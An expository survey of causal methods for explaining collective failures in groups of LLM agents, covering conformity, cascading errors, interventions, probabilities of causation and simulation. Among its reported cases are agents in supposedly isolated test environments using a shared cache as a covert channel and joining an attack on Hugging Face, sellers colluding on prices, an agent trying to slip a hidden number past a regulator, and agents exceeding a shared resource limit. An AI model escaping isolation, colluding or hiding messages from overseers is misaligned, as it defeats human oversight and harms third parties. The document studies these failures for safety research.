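# Causal methods for explaining and changing the collective behaviour of interacting AI agents

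## Local rules, shared protocols and collective failures

Causal methods for multi-agent AI are used to find out why a group of interacting AI programs behaves as it does, and what would make it behave differently. They combine simulation, controlled experiments and the mathematics of cause and effect. Researchers turned to them because a group can fail even when every member passes its tests alone, and developers still mostly test one model at a time.

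The members of these groups are LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and an LLM agent is a program that uses one to choose its next message or action based on the situation. The rest of the program gives the model its instructions (the prompt), records earlier steps, carries out the chosen action and returns the result to the model. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent by a policy, a function that takes everything the agent has observed, received and done so far and returns a probability for each available action. The same agent can therefore act differently in the same situation, so a single run of an experiment gives little evidence of how the group usually behaves.

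One agent can affect another only through something the other reads. This is often a message, such as a task that a planning agent gives to a worker, but it can also be a price in a market, a feed of posts on a social platform, or shared memory, which sometimes becomes a channel between agents by accident. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments used a shared software cache as a message board. The research organisation METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on it, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

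### Three levels

Suppose three agents check each other's work by judging whether claims are true or false, and each is wrong one time in ten when tested alone. The local rule is how one agent responds to what it can observe. Here, each agent adopts any earlier verdict it sees and otherwise judges the claim itself. A protocol variable is a feature of the interaction that a designer can set, in this example whether the agents see earlier verdicts before giving their own. The collective outcome is a measured property of the whole group, here the share of claims on which the majority verdict is wrong.

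When verdicts are hidden, all three agents judge for themselves. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only if at least two agents err, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. When the agents speak in turn and can see earlier verdicts, the later agents copy the first one, so the group is wrong whenever the first speaker is, with probability 0.1. The group's error rate more than triples and every vote is unanimous, although the local rule is unchanged and each agent is still right nine times in ten. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because an agent on its own has nobody to copy.

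Real agents defer less readily than these, but many still tend to defer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a study of debates between models, reports that agents most often drop a correct answer for an incorrect one when no other agent shares the correct answer, and do so less often as more peers share it. The size of the effect varies a good deal. On one set of school mathematics problems, the middle-ranked of the three models gave way far more often than the strongest or the weakest.

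Huang and colleagues reported a starker case, in which five agents handle a patient's file in sequence. A guideline analyst proposes the correct treatment. A senior clinician, whose prompt gives it strong biases, then recommends a worse one, and an auditor and a summariser complete the plan. When the prompts did not mention the clinician's standing, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the auditor and the summariser were told that the clinician was highly experienced, but also that authorities may be wrong, all ten final plans followed the clinician's recommendation of the worse treatment.

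That group contained one agent with a deliberate flaw, but in another of their tests no agent had one. When GPT-4o received an ambiguous request directly from a user, it asked what the user meant every time. The same model never asked when it was the first agent in a travel-booking or trading pipeline, where its job was to turn requests into instructions for other agents. Given a request that mentioned Springfield, for example, it picked one of the many places with that name and continued. There were only three runs per condition, but the difference was consistent. Testing the model alone would have missed this failure.

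### Kinds of collective failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures by whether the designer wants the agents to cooperate and by how much the agents' objectives overlap. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to cooperate. Conflict occurs when agents whose objectives only partly overlap fail to cooperate, and it covers any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for the others. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although the designer wanted them to compete, as when rival sellers keep prices high together.

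A driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows that agents can miscoordinate just because they learned different conventions, even when each convention works well among drivers who share it. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on a convention of pulling left. When paired in simulated traffic, these models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which Piatti and colleagues had models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models of 2024 prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

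Conformity and cascading error describe how a failure spreads, whatever the agents' goals. An agent conforms when it moves further towards the majority's view than its own evidence warrants. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites six studies in which a unanimous majority of peers overrode a model's own answers to questions of fact, perception or preference. An error cascades when one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input and is passed on. Hammond and colleagues class such propagation under "network effects", one of seven risk factors that can contribute to any of their three failure modes. The others are information asymmetries, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that the group has but no single member does) and security weaknesses specific to groups.

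Huang and colleagues report the widest set of experiments on these failures in a paper that the ICML machine-learning conference lists as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Their 15 scenarios include the clinical line and the ambiguous requests. The table shows some of the others.

| Setting | What counted as failure | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers post prices for ten rounds, and the cheapest wins the sale | Prices climb, or stay high | 1 of 5 runs with plain prompts; 0 of 5 with advice to value long-term returns; 3 of 5 with a patient, reward-seeking persona on top |
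| One drone relays map values to another that cannot see the map | The relay passes on a false value | 72 of 128 reports |
| Seven fast news readers, three careful checkers and a summariser judge a false story | The final verdict calls the story true | 6 of 10 runs |
| Three agents share out three compulsory steps, two of them poorly rewarded | A step still has no taker after five rounds | 3 of 3 runs |
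| A product report passes through an engineer, an advertising designer and a product manager | The advertisement departs from the report, on a scale from 1 to 10 | Averages of 5.67 to 7.33 across five products |
| One agent tries to slip a secret number past a regulator | The receiving agent recovers the number | 0 of 10 runs |

In another conflict scenario, five agents share 20 units of computing power. If their requests total more than 20, the server gives each agent its request multiplied by (20 / total)². When every agent asks for 8, the total is 40 and each receives 8 × (20/40)² = 2. Each would have received 4 if they had all asked for 4. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts, including one that ranked staying within the limit above the agent's own results, and the agents exceeded the limit under all three.

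These experiments show that the failures occur, but they are a poor guide to how often deployed agents would fail, because the runs are few and several scenarios used models that were already old in 2026, such as GPT-4o and its smaller version. The price experiment had three collusive runs in the persona condition and none with the long-term advice. If the persona made no difference, all three would still fall in that condition one time in twelve, so the result is only suggestive. The clinical result is much stronger, since chance would produce a clean split of ten against ten in that direction about once in 185,000 tries. Huang and colleagues describe their method as varying the interaction while keeping roles, prompts and objectives fixed, but the price conditions differ in the wording of the prompt, which changes the local rule.

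### Why watching a group is not enough

Suppose a log records that agent A gave a wrong answer, and agent B read A's message and then gave the same wrong answer. A may have misled B, but both agents may also run on the same base model, the trained network underneath their prompts, in which case B might have made the mistake without reading A's message.

Models can make many of the same mistakes without interacting. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave separately to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. Someone who watched those two models converse and attributed their shared mistakes to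 persuasion would be almost entirely wrong. Their shared base model is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even though neither affects the other.

The usual remedy is to mix models from different companies, and it helps less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues found that shared developers and architectures raise agreement on errors, but also that more accurate models make more similar mistakes even when their makers and designs differ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out what this means for two checkers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each checker wrongly accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes. The share of false claims that gets past both is then

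p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers miss 10% and 5% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.5% of false claims. If the better checker misses only claims that the other also misses, both miss 5%, ten times as many, though each checker is as accurate as before. The 2.8% in the three-agent example also assumed independence. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activations, and found that pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a different method of reading the activations.

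A shared input can also be a common cause, making agents look coordinated to an observer even when they don't communicate. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) made four separate calls to one model and asked each whether to take part in an activity that a third of the group should join. Each prompt included an irrelevant identifier. When all four prompts had the same identifier, 91% of groups were unanimous for GPT-6 Sol and 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Independent choices would have given 19% and 22%. Both models tended to treat the identifier as a number and to join if it fell in the lowest third of its range.

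What separates influence from common cause is an intervention: setting one variable from outside while the rest of the system runs as before. In the case of A and B, the experimenter deletes A's message, leaves everything else alone and lets B answer again. The run without the change is the matched baseline. If B gives the same wrong answer just as often either way, A's message did nothing. (Structural causal models, sets of equations that say what each variable depends on, make this reasoning exact.)

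Abrahamsson and colleagues report an intervention with the opposite result. Two agents each held half of a calculation, and two others had unrelated sums. All four shared a store of named entries, but their prompts described it as a private workspace and didn't mention other agents. In two independently built versions of the experiment, both partners reached the correct joint answer in 49 and 47 of 50 runs. When the experimenters made the store actually private without changing its interface, the number fell to 0 of 50 in both versions. The shared store, a protocol variable, therefore carried the information. The experimenters also changed the local rule by deleting the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt. With GPT-6 Astra, this reduced the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50.

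Researchers can't rerun a live platform with one sentence removed and everything else the same, so much of this work uses agent-based models. These are simulations that specify individual agents and their interactions, but not the collective outcome. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, households with only a mild preference for neighbours of their own kind end up in sharply segregated districts, though no rule in the model requires segregation. Schelling could write down his local rule in full, whereas a researcher working with LLM agents can write the prompt but has to measure how the agents respond to it.

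Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) used such a simulation in *Agentic Microphysics* to study herding on a news feed. On many real feeds, popular items also appear near the top, so an observer cannot tell whether readers follow the crowd or just take what comes first. The researchers randomly reordered 48 items before each visit and separately varied whether agents could see earlier likes. Agents picked almost entirely from the top few positions, and likes affected their choices only among the items there.

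Pierucci and colleagues argue that neither a list of failure types nor a record of failures can show what causes them or what would stop them. They set three tasks for experiments on agent groups. The first is to find which local rules and interactions are enough to produce a given failure. The second is to find the group's tipping point, where a small change in some variable produces a large change in the outcome. The third is to find what a designer can change to prevent the failure, and for this task a simulation result is useful only if it also holds for deployed agents.

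## When a rule is enough to produce a failure

Researchers looked for rules that are enough to produce a group pattern long before LLM agents existed. *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 1999) described the standard experiment, in which researchers place simulated agents in a suitable environment, let them interact under simple local rules, and see whether the pattern appears. If it does, the rules have generative sufficiency for that pattern. Epstein's motto was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." By this test, proving that a group would stay in some state once it got there does not explain the state's emergence, because the proof doesn't show how the group got there.

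The motto does not work in reverse, because rules that grow a pattern are only a candidate explanation for it, and some candidates are poor. Epstein's example is a well-known computer-drawn fern, produced by repeating a few geometric operations. The finished picture looks like a real spleenwort, but the program draws the tip first, then some outer branches, then a piece of root, then more of the tip, which is not how any fern grows.

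A simulation that fails to produce the pattern it was built to explain can be just as informative. Epstein and his colleagues simulated the Kayenta Anasazi, a people who farmed a valley in Arizona until they vanished from it around 1300. The researchers reconstructed the valley's water, soil and harvests year by year, and gave simulated households rules for choosing farmland and homes. The simulated population rose and fell with the environment and crashed around 1300, but it did not disappear. Epstein took this to mean that the valley could still have supported some people, so something other than food probably made the last of them leave.

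### Four different claims

"This rule causes the failure" can mean that the rule can produce the failure, that it usually does, that the failure needs the rule, or that the rule produced a particular failure in deployment. One simulated run in which the failure appears is enough to show that the rule can produce it. Showing that it usually does takes many runs, and the result applies only to conditions like those simulated. To show that the failure needs the rule, a researcher would have to exclude every other way of producing it, though removing the rule and counting the remaining failures is a good start. Tracing the cause of a particular failure in deployment is a separate problem that requires evidence from that deployment.

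Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation make "enough" and "needed" into quantities. The probability of sufficiency concerns runs with neither the rule nor a failure, and is the chance that such a run would have failed if the rule had been present. The probability of necessity concerns runs with both, and is the chance that such a run would not have failed without the rule. Let F₁ be the outcome that a run would have with the rule and F₀ its outcome without the rule, with 1 for failure and 0 for no failure. Then

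sufficiency = P(F₁ = 1 | rule absent, F₀ = 0)

necessity = P(F₀ = 0 | rule present, F₁ = 1).

Each run shows only one of its two outcomes, so failure rates alone do not determine these numbers. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give conditions under which they do. One is that no confounder affects both the failure and which runs have the rule, which an experimenter can ensure by assigning the rule at random. The other is that the rule never prevents a failure, so any run that would fail without it would also fail with it. If f₁ is the failure rate with the rule and f₀ the rate without it, then

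sufficiency = (f₁ − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

necessity = (f₁ − f₀) / f₁.

Suppose 90% of runs fail with the rule and 40% fail without it. Out of 100 starting situations, 40 lead to failure either way, 50 lead to failure only with the rule, and 10 never do. Of the 60 that succeed without the rule, 50 fail when it is added, so sufficiency is (0.9 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.83. Of the 90 that fail with the rule, 50 succeed when it is removed, so necessity is (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.9 = 0.56. Adding this rule would make most otherwise successful runs fail, but removing it would still leave 44% of the failures. In the clinical experiment described earlier, all ten plans went wrong when the prompts mentioned the clinician's standing and none did otherwise, so both estimates are 1, though they are based on only ten runs per condition.

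Tian and Pearl show that the two formulas give only lower limits if the rule sometimes prevents failures. In the example, the rule could be causing 60 failures and preventing 10, which would produce the same 90% and 40%. Sufficiency could then be anywhere from 0.83 to 1, and necessity from 0.56 to 0.67.

Harmful rules sometimes prevent failures. Among the three checking agents from earlier, each wrong one time in ten, copying raised the group's error rate from 2.8% to 10%, so the formulas give a necessity of 0.72 and a sufficiency of 0.074. But copying prevents a failure when the first agent is right and both others would have been wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. It causes a failure when the first agent is wrong and both others would have been right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The true necessity is therefore 0.081 / 0.1 = 0.81, so about four in five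 of the copying group's failures would not have happened without copying. The true sufficiency is 0.081 / 0.972 = 0.083, so copying would cause a failure on only about 8% of the claims that the group would otherwise have judged correctly.

More detailed records can replace the assumption about prevention. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) narrows the limits by using other measured variables. For the checkers, recording whether the first agent was right is enough. When it is wrong, the copying group always fails and the independent group fails 19% of the time, so copying causes the failure in the other 81% of these cases. When it is right, the copying group never fails, so copying causes no failures. The first agent is wrong 10% of the time, so the exact probability that copying causes a failure is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081.

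### Different rules, same pattern

Three agents that share a base model and make exactly the same mistakes would vote just like the copying group, but hiding the verdicts would help only the copiers. Many combinations of individual actions can produce the same collective outcome. Even a full record of the actions may not identify the rule behind them, since two rules can agree in every situation that came up and differ in others. Chesney, Jaffer and Pasley (2024), in *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest*, compare the problem to throwing a loaded die against a slope. With the right slope, every number comes up equally often, and a person who saw only the results would think the die was fair. To choose between rules that fit equally well, Epstein advised collecting more evidence about individuals, in a psychology laboratory if necessary.

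Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, tried to distinguish between rival explanations of a traffic jam. In a 2008 experiment by Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues, 22 people drove around a 230-metre circle at about 30 km/h, and stop-and-go waves formed although nothing blocked the road. Qi and Guan simulated the circle with 22 LLM agents as drivers, all using Zhipu AI's model GLM-4-Flash and the same prompt. Every half second, each agent received its speed, the gap to the car in front and the last five seconds of history, and replied with a change of speed. Ordinary code carried out the change and overrode it when a collision threatened. The agents considered safe distances in their written reasoning, but the cars still formed waves. They averaged 5.4 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.12. Cars under the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car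 ahead, kept a steady speed of 7.8 metres per second.

Traffic theory has several explanations for such waves, including random jolts, differences between drivers, slow reactions, and driving rules that amplify small disturbances. Qi and Guan ran six controls to test these explanations.

| Fleet | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| LLM drivers, usual settings | 2.12 |
| Formula drivers with random jolts | 0.157 |
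| Formula drivers with jolts that persist for about half a second | 0.366 |
| Formula drivers who prefer different gaps | below 0.001 |
| Formula drivers with a half-second delay | below 0.001 |
| Drivers under a different formula that can amplify disturbances, worst run | 0.035 |
| LLM drivers at sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.97 to 2.18 |

None of the classical explanations produced comparable waves, and changing the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words, had little effect. Qi and Guan therefore concluded that they had found a new mechanism they call sustained heterogeneity, in which agents in nearly the same situation keep choosing different speeds. Ten seconds into one run, for example, three neighbouring cars all had gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres. Two of the agents slowed by 0.1 metres per second, while the third, which had the smallest gap, sped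 up by 0.5. They propose that such differences gradually shrink the gaps until a car brakes hard, and the braking then spreads backwards around the ring.

The experiment shows that these agents can jam the ring, but the case for a new mechanism is much weaker. In the LLM cars, a simple controller normally converts the requested speed change into acceleration, and the Intelligent Driver Model mainly takes over when the gap is already short. In four of the six controls, the Intelligent Driver Model sets the acceleration all the time, and it damps disturbances strongly. Qi and Guan calculate that a car using it in free-flowing traffic passes on only about 18% of a wave like those on the ring. These four comparisons therefore change both how the speed is chosen and how it is smoothed. A better control would feed random speed changes, as large and as frequent as the LLM's, through the LLM cars'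 controller.

The figures below 0.001 are also odd. Qi and Guan state that every car received random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². According to their noise tests, this should have produced a speed variation of about 0.035, so those fleets seem to have run without the noise. A perfectly even line of cars will stay even if undisturbed, whether or not the traffic is stable. The temperature result doesn't rule out an ordinary instability either, because a tiny disturbance in an unstable system can grow into a full-sized wave.

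One of Qi and Guan's additional runs raises doubts about the last step, in which the safety code's hard braking amplifies the disturbance. When they cut that code back to a minimum, speeds varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.00. This suggests the waves do not need the hard braking, but the run also had 7,848 collisions, which makes it hard to interpret. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and did not run the obvious experiment of forcing all the agents to share a target speed. If the waves persisted in that experiment, disagreement between the agents could not be driving them.

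Whatever the mechanism is, it is enough to cause a jam only under certain conditions. With ten cars on the ring, the gaps were about 18.5 metres and even a fleet of LLM drivers flowed freely. With 22 cars, five of them with LLM drivers, 6 of 11 runs jammed, so the estimated sufficiency of those five drivers is 0.55. Their estimated necessity is 1, because the formula drivers never jammed on their own. With six LLM drivers, all ten runs jammed.

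### Searching for rival rules

Qi and Guan tested the rival explanations they could think of. Epstein's *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) describes a way to automate the search for others. The researcher starts with the group pattern and has a program evolve individual rules that reproduce it. The aim is to find as many of these rules as possible, although no search is guaranteed to find them all.

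The researcher first chooses a target, such as alcohol consumption in New York State since 1984, then the building blocks of a rule and the ways a rule may combine them. In one of Epstein's examples, the building blocks were the pleasure an agent gets from drinking, how much it thinks others drink, how much it thinks they disapprove, and its autonomy. Rules could combine these using addition, subtraction, multiplication and square roots. A fitness measure then scores each rule by how close the simulation comes to the target when the agents follow that rule. The score may include a penalty for complexity, because otherwise the search can produce rules that nobody can interpret.

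The search usually uses genetic programming, which Chesney and colleagues describe. The program starts with a set of random rules, nearly all of them useless, and scores each one. It then builds the next generation by copying some rules unchanged, altering a random part of others, and swapping parts between pairs. Rules with higher scores are more likely to be selected each time. The program repeats this until it reaches a set number of generations or a good enough score.

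In the drinking example, the rule that fitted best was also the most complicated, with square roots nested three deep, and the simplest of the top eight fitted worst. But in a search for rules that produce racially mixed neighbourhoods, rules did well using only two of the available building blocks, the share of neighbours of the agent's own race and how often the agent had moved before. Evolved rules can also contain many unnecessary parts. Chesney and colleagues searched for a rule that would divide a resource equally, and found one made up of a long inequality that is always true, followed by the instruction to take one unit.

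Chesney and colleagues also tested the program on an existing simulation of civil unrest whose rule they already knew. In it, a citizen riots if grievance, minus risk aversion times the estimated chance of arrest, exceeds a threshold. They recorded 122,160 observations of individual agents, with 38 variables each, and had the program search for the rule. The rule it found scored 98.07% on a measure that gives equal weight to predicting who riots and who doesn't. Under this rule, a citizen riots only if the police pose no risk and at least one of three other conditions holds: the citizen has just started moving, is already rioting, or suffers hardship greater than the square of the government's legitimacy. When they put this rule and two other evolved rules into the simulation, the outbreaks looked much the same as before.

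Both riot rules fit what has happened so far, but they make different predictions about what would happen next. Making every citizen more risk-averse would reduce rioting under the original rule but change nothing under the evolved one, which does not include risk aversion. A set of rival rules may therefore be most useful for choosing an experiment where their predictions differ.

An ingredient found in every successful rule may not be necessary. One group that Chesney and colleagues discuss analysed 10,000 evolved rules to see which ingredients contributed most to the fit, which is a sensible way to choose what to test. But the program that evolved the rules can only recombine the ingredients it was given, tends to keep whatever worked early on, and stops at an arbitrary point with infinitely many rules untried.

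For LLM agents, the building blocks could be lines of a prompt or features of the messages that an agent reads. The obstacle is the time each run takes. A single ring-road run with 22 LLM drivers took 13,200 model calls and an estimated 10 to 15 hours, so scoring 1,000 rules with one run each would take more than a year.

### A scale for plausible mechanisms

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) proposes the Mechanism Plausibility Scale, which rates how much a simulation offers beyond reproducing a pattern. The scale has four ordinary levels and one that is unreachable, and the paper illustrates it with LLM agents on a simulated social network.

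At Level 0, the researchers only run a simulation and watch the agents post and reply. At Level 1, the simulation produces a measurable target, such as opinions clustering into opposed camps. Zhao and colleagues call this a phenomenal model. The prompts, the network or the feed could be responsible, and the model doesn't show which. At Level 2, the researchers propose a mechanism, for instance that agents respond to posts they agree with and the feed then promotes those posts. They also state which part of the code represents which part of the real platform. Schelling's segregation model is an example of Level 2.

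Level 3 adds evidence that could prove the proposal wrong. The researchers might take the agents' starting opinions from surveys, copy a real platform's ranking method, and check whether polarisation falls when the feed promotes popular posts less. Level Ω lies beyond this and would require them to confirm every part of the mechanism. Zhao and colleagues regard it as a fiction, because each answer raises further questions about how the parts work.

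Zhao and colleagues applied the scale to 15 published simulations and found that several papers made the mistake of treating evidence about single agents as evidence about the group. In one, agents could reason about fake news and decide whether to share it, and the paper used this to support its account of how fake news spreads through a population.

The scale is less useful as a measuring instrument. Two reviewers rated the papers independently, and their agreement was only 0.207 on a statistic where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After the team clarified the instructions and asked for separate ratings of agents and groups, agreement reached 0.503 for agents but only 0.255 for groups. The team then turned the scale into a checklist. One of its worked examples puts the Anasazi simulation at Level 3 and credits it with reproducing the abandonment of the valley, but Epstein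 reported in 1999 that the simulation failed to reproduce this.

### Predicting an intervention without the mechanism

Zhao and colleagues argue that phenomenal models "cannot be used to test counterfactual scenarios" because these models lack the relevant causal structure. They use an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers correctly, even though most people don't multiply that way.

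Taken literally, the argument goes too far. Changing one of the numbers is an intervention, and the sticks still predict what a careful person will then answer. They cannot predict the effect of tiredness, or of taking away the person's pencil and paper. Similarly, a finding that 90% of groups fail with some rule and 40% without it describes no mechanism. It still predicts what removing the rule would do in similar groups, because the experimenters got the numbers by adding and removing the rule.

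Epstein's 2023 essay gives a larger example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists used equations with no individual people in them to estimate how much vaccination would produce herd immunity. The equations did not help persuade frightened or misinformed people to accept the vaccine, because that required some understanding of individuals. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between horizontal causation, from one variable to another, and vertical causation, in which interacting individuals produce the group's behaviour.

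A model needs a relation that still holds when someone intervenes. A barometer predicts the weather well, but moving its needle by hand does not bring rain. Zhao and colleagues accept part of this. They say that checking predictions against outcomes may be enough for situations that researchers have tested or can test, but that mechanisms matter for new interventions.

The ring-road study includes a small test of that last point. On the 22-car ring, every run jammed when 27% of the cars had LLM drivers. None jammed fully in three runs on a ring twice as long, with twice as many cars and the same share of LLM drivers, so simply extending the first result to the larger ring would have given the wrong prediction. Qi and Guan's account of the mechanism did no better. In their formula, the share of LLM drivers needed for a jam is inversely proportional to the number of cars, so doubling the ring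 should halve that share if nothing else in the formula changes. In the experiment, the share went up. Qi and Guan attribute this to the additional formula-driven cars, which damp each wave as it travels around the ring. That may be right, but they would need to test it on a ring of another size.

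## Agent simulations as causal models

A structural causal model expresses the difference between a barometer's needle moving by itself and someone turning it by hand. For the barometer, three equations are enough:

pressure = U₁

needle = f(pressure, U₂)

rain = g(pressure, U₃)

The U variables are outside inputs, such as friction in the dial, which the model does not explain. In general, a structural causal model consists of the variables to be explained, an outside input and an equation for each, and a probability distribution over the outside inputs. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and its outside input. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph, which in the standard version has no loops. All the randomness is in the outside inputs, so once their values are fixed, the equations determine every other variable.

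Judea Pearl's do-operator represents an intervention. The operation do(needle = low) replaces the needle's equation with the constant "low", which removes every arrow into the needle, and leaves the other equations unchanged. P(rain | needle = low) is the chance of rain on days when the needle happens to be low, and this chance is high. P(rain | do(needle = low)) is the chance of rain after someone sets the needle to low. It equals the ordinary chance of rain because the needle does not appear in the rain equation.

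In most real systems, researchers have to guess the equations. In a simulation, they are already in the code.

### An epidemic on a grid

Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, show how to rewrite a simulated epidemic in this form. Each cell of a square grid is one agent, who is susceptible, infected or recovered. All agents update at once. A susceptible agent with k infected neighbours, out of the four cells next to it, becomes infected with probability

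p = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

Here α is the chance of catching the disease from one infected neighbour in one step, and (1 − α)ᵏ is the chance of not catching it from any of k infected neighbours. If α is 0.2, one infected neighbour gives p = 0.2 and two give 0.36. Infected agents recover with probability β, and recovered agents become susceptible again with probability γ.

The variables are each agent's state and the values of α, β and γ at every step, plus the share of agents infected at the start. The main outside inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each agent at each step. A susceptible agent becomes infected if its number is below p. For example, an agent that draws 0.3 becomes infected if it has two infected neighbours but not if it has one.

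Neighbours can infect each other, so a graph with one variable per agent would contain loops. Unrolling the graph over time gives each agent a separate variable at each step, so every arrow points forward in time and the loops disappear. For example, agent A's state at step 1 affects agent B's at step 2, which affects A's at step 3. The unrolled graph is very large. A grid of 50 by 50 agents has 250,000 state variables after 100 steps.

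A conversation between LLM agents unrolls in the same way. Each message is a variable, the agent that writes it is the equation, and the random numbers used to choose its words are the outside input. When the three checkers from earlier speak in turn, arrows run from the first verdict to the later ones, and hiding earlier verdicts from later checkers removes those arrows. The time steps have to be short enough that two agents can't affect each other within the same step. If they exchange ten messages in one recorded step, the loop comes back.

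Dyer and colleagues represent a lockdown by setting α to 0 for a few steps, which they admit is crude. If θₜ stands for the three probabilities at step t, the intervention is do(θₜ = (0, β, γ)) for each of those steps. No agents catch the disease during the lockdown, but infected agents recover as before.

### Running the same history twice

If researchers save the random draws, they can run the same epidemic again with a lockdown added. The two runs are identical until the lockdown starts, so the lockdown must have caused any later difference. The second run is a counterfactual, showing what would have happened in this particular epidemic with a lockdown. In the previous section, researchers could see each run's outcome either with a rule or without it. With saved draws, they can see both and count how often the rule was sufficient or necessary.

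Those counts depend on how the program uses its random draws. Suppose a single draw u decides each run, and runs without the rule fail when u is below 0.4. If runs with the rule fail when u is below 0.9, the rule never prevents a failure. If they fail when u is above 0.1 instead, the rule prevents a failure whenever u is below 0.1. In both cases the failure rate is 40% without the rule and 90% with it, but necessity differs, as in the earlier example with those rates. A claim about what would have happened in one run therefore needs some reason to think that the program handles chance as the real system does.

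Reusing draws is also difficult when they all come from one central stream of random numbers, as they do in most agent-based simulations in epidemiology, according to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024). Starting the stream from the same seed gives the same numbers in the same order, but not necessarily to the same events. If a vaccinated agent no longer needs a draw, the next agent gets its number, and every later draw also shifts by one place. The runs then differ for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. The remedy in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) is event-keyed hashing, which computes each draw from the identity of the event, such as agent i meeting agent j at time t. The epidemic grid avoids the problem because each agent has its own draw at every step.

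Properly matched draws can greatly reduce the computing needed. If outcomes have variance σ² in both conditions and paired outcomes have correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − r). A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of ten compared with independent draws.

This would be especially useful for LLM agents, whose runs are slow and expensive. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. One way to choose the next token is to add a random number to each candidate's score and pick the candidate with the highest total. Anyone running the model on their own machine can save these numbers and reuse them after changing the prompt.

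Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, explain why reusing saved token draws can give silly answers. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The researcher wants to know what it would have done on meeting a lion, but in the lion scene option 2 is to confront the animal. The saved draws make the token "2" more likely, so reusing them makes the agent more likely to confront the lion, although its only observed choice was cautious. Pona and colleagues instead classify the original choice by its meaning, here cautious or courageous, and carry that over to the new scene. In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, their method kept meanings more consistent than reusing the draws did. However, they designed it to do that, and nobody can observe what the agent would have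 done. Claims about individual runs also depend on which categories the researcher picks, though Pona and colleagues prove that the average effect of an intervention does not.

Rerunning a simulation is harder still when the model is on a company's servers, because the researcher may be unable to see or fix the random draws and the company may update the model between runs. Such updates are also a problem for replaying a failed run from its log. If the rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be the intervention, the draws or the update. A more practical method is to run both conditions many times over the same period and compare how often each outcome occurs. The comparison of shared and private memory described earlier used 50 runs of each, and the results differed so much that it needed no matched draws.

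### When a simpler model is faithful

A full simulation is often too slow for trying out many interventions, so researchers replace it with a surrogate, a simpler and faster model. They can use causal abstraction to test whether the surrogate can be trusted. It requires that intervening in the full simulation and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention in the surrogate.

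For the epidemic, the summary τ counts the susceptible, infected and recovered agents at each step. A second map, ω, translates each intervention on the grid into one on the simple model. The simple model is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention ι that matters to the researcher,

τ(P_ι) = P′_ω(ι).

The left side is the distribution of summarised grid runs under the intervention, and the right side is the distribution the simple model produces under the translated intervention.

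Exact agreement is usually too much to ask, because the summary discards things that affect what happens next. Two infected agents side by side have six susceptible neighbours between them, whereas two far apart have eight. The expected number of new infections is 6α in one case and 8α in the other, even though the counts are the same. Dyer and colleagues therefore measure the abstraction error:

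error = E_ι∼η [ d( τ(P_ι), P′_ω(ι) ) ].

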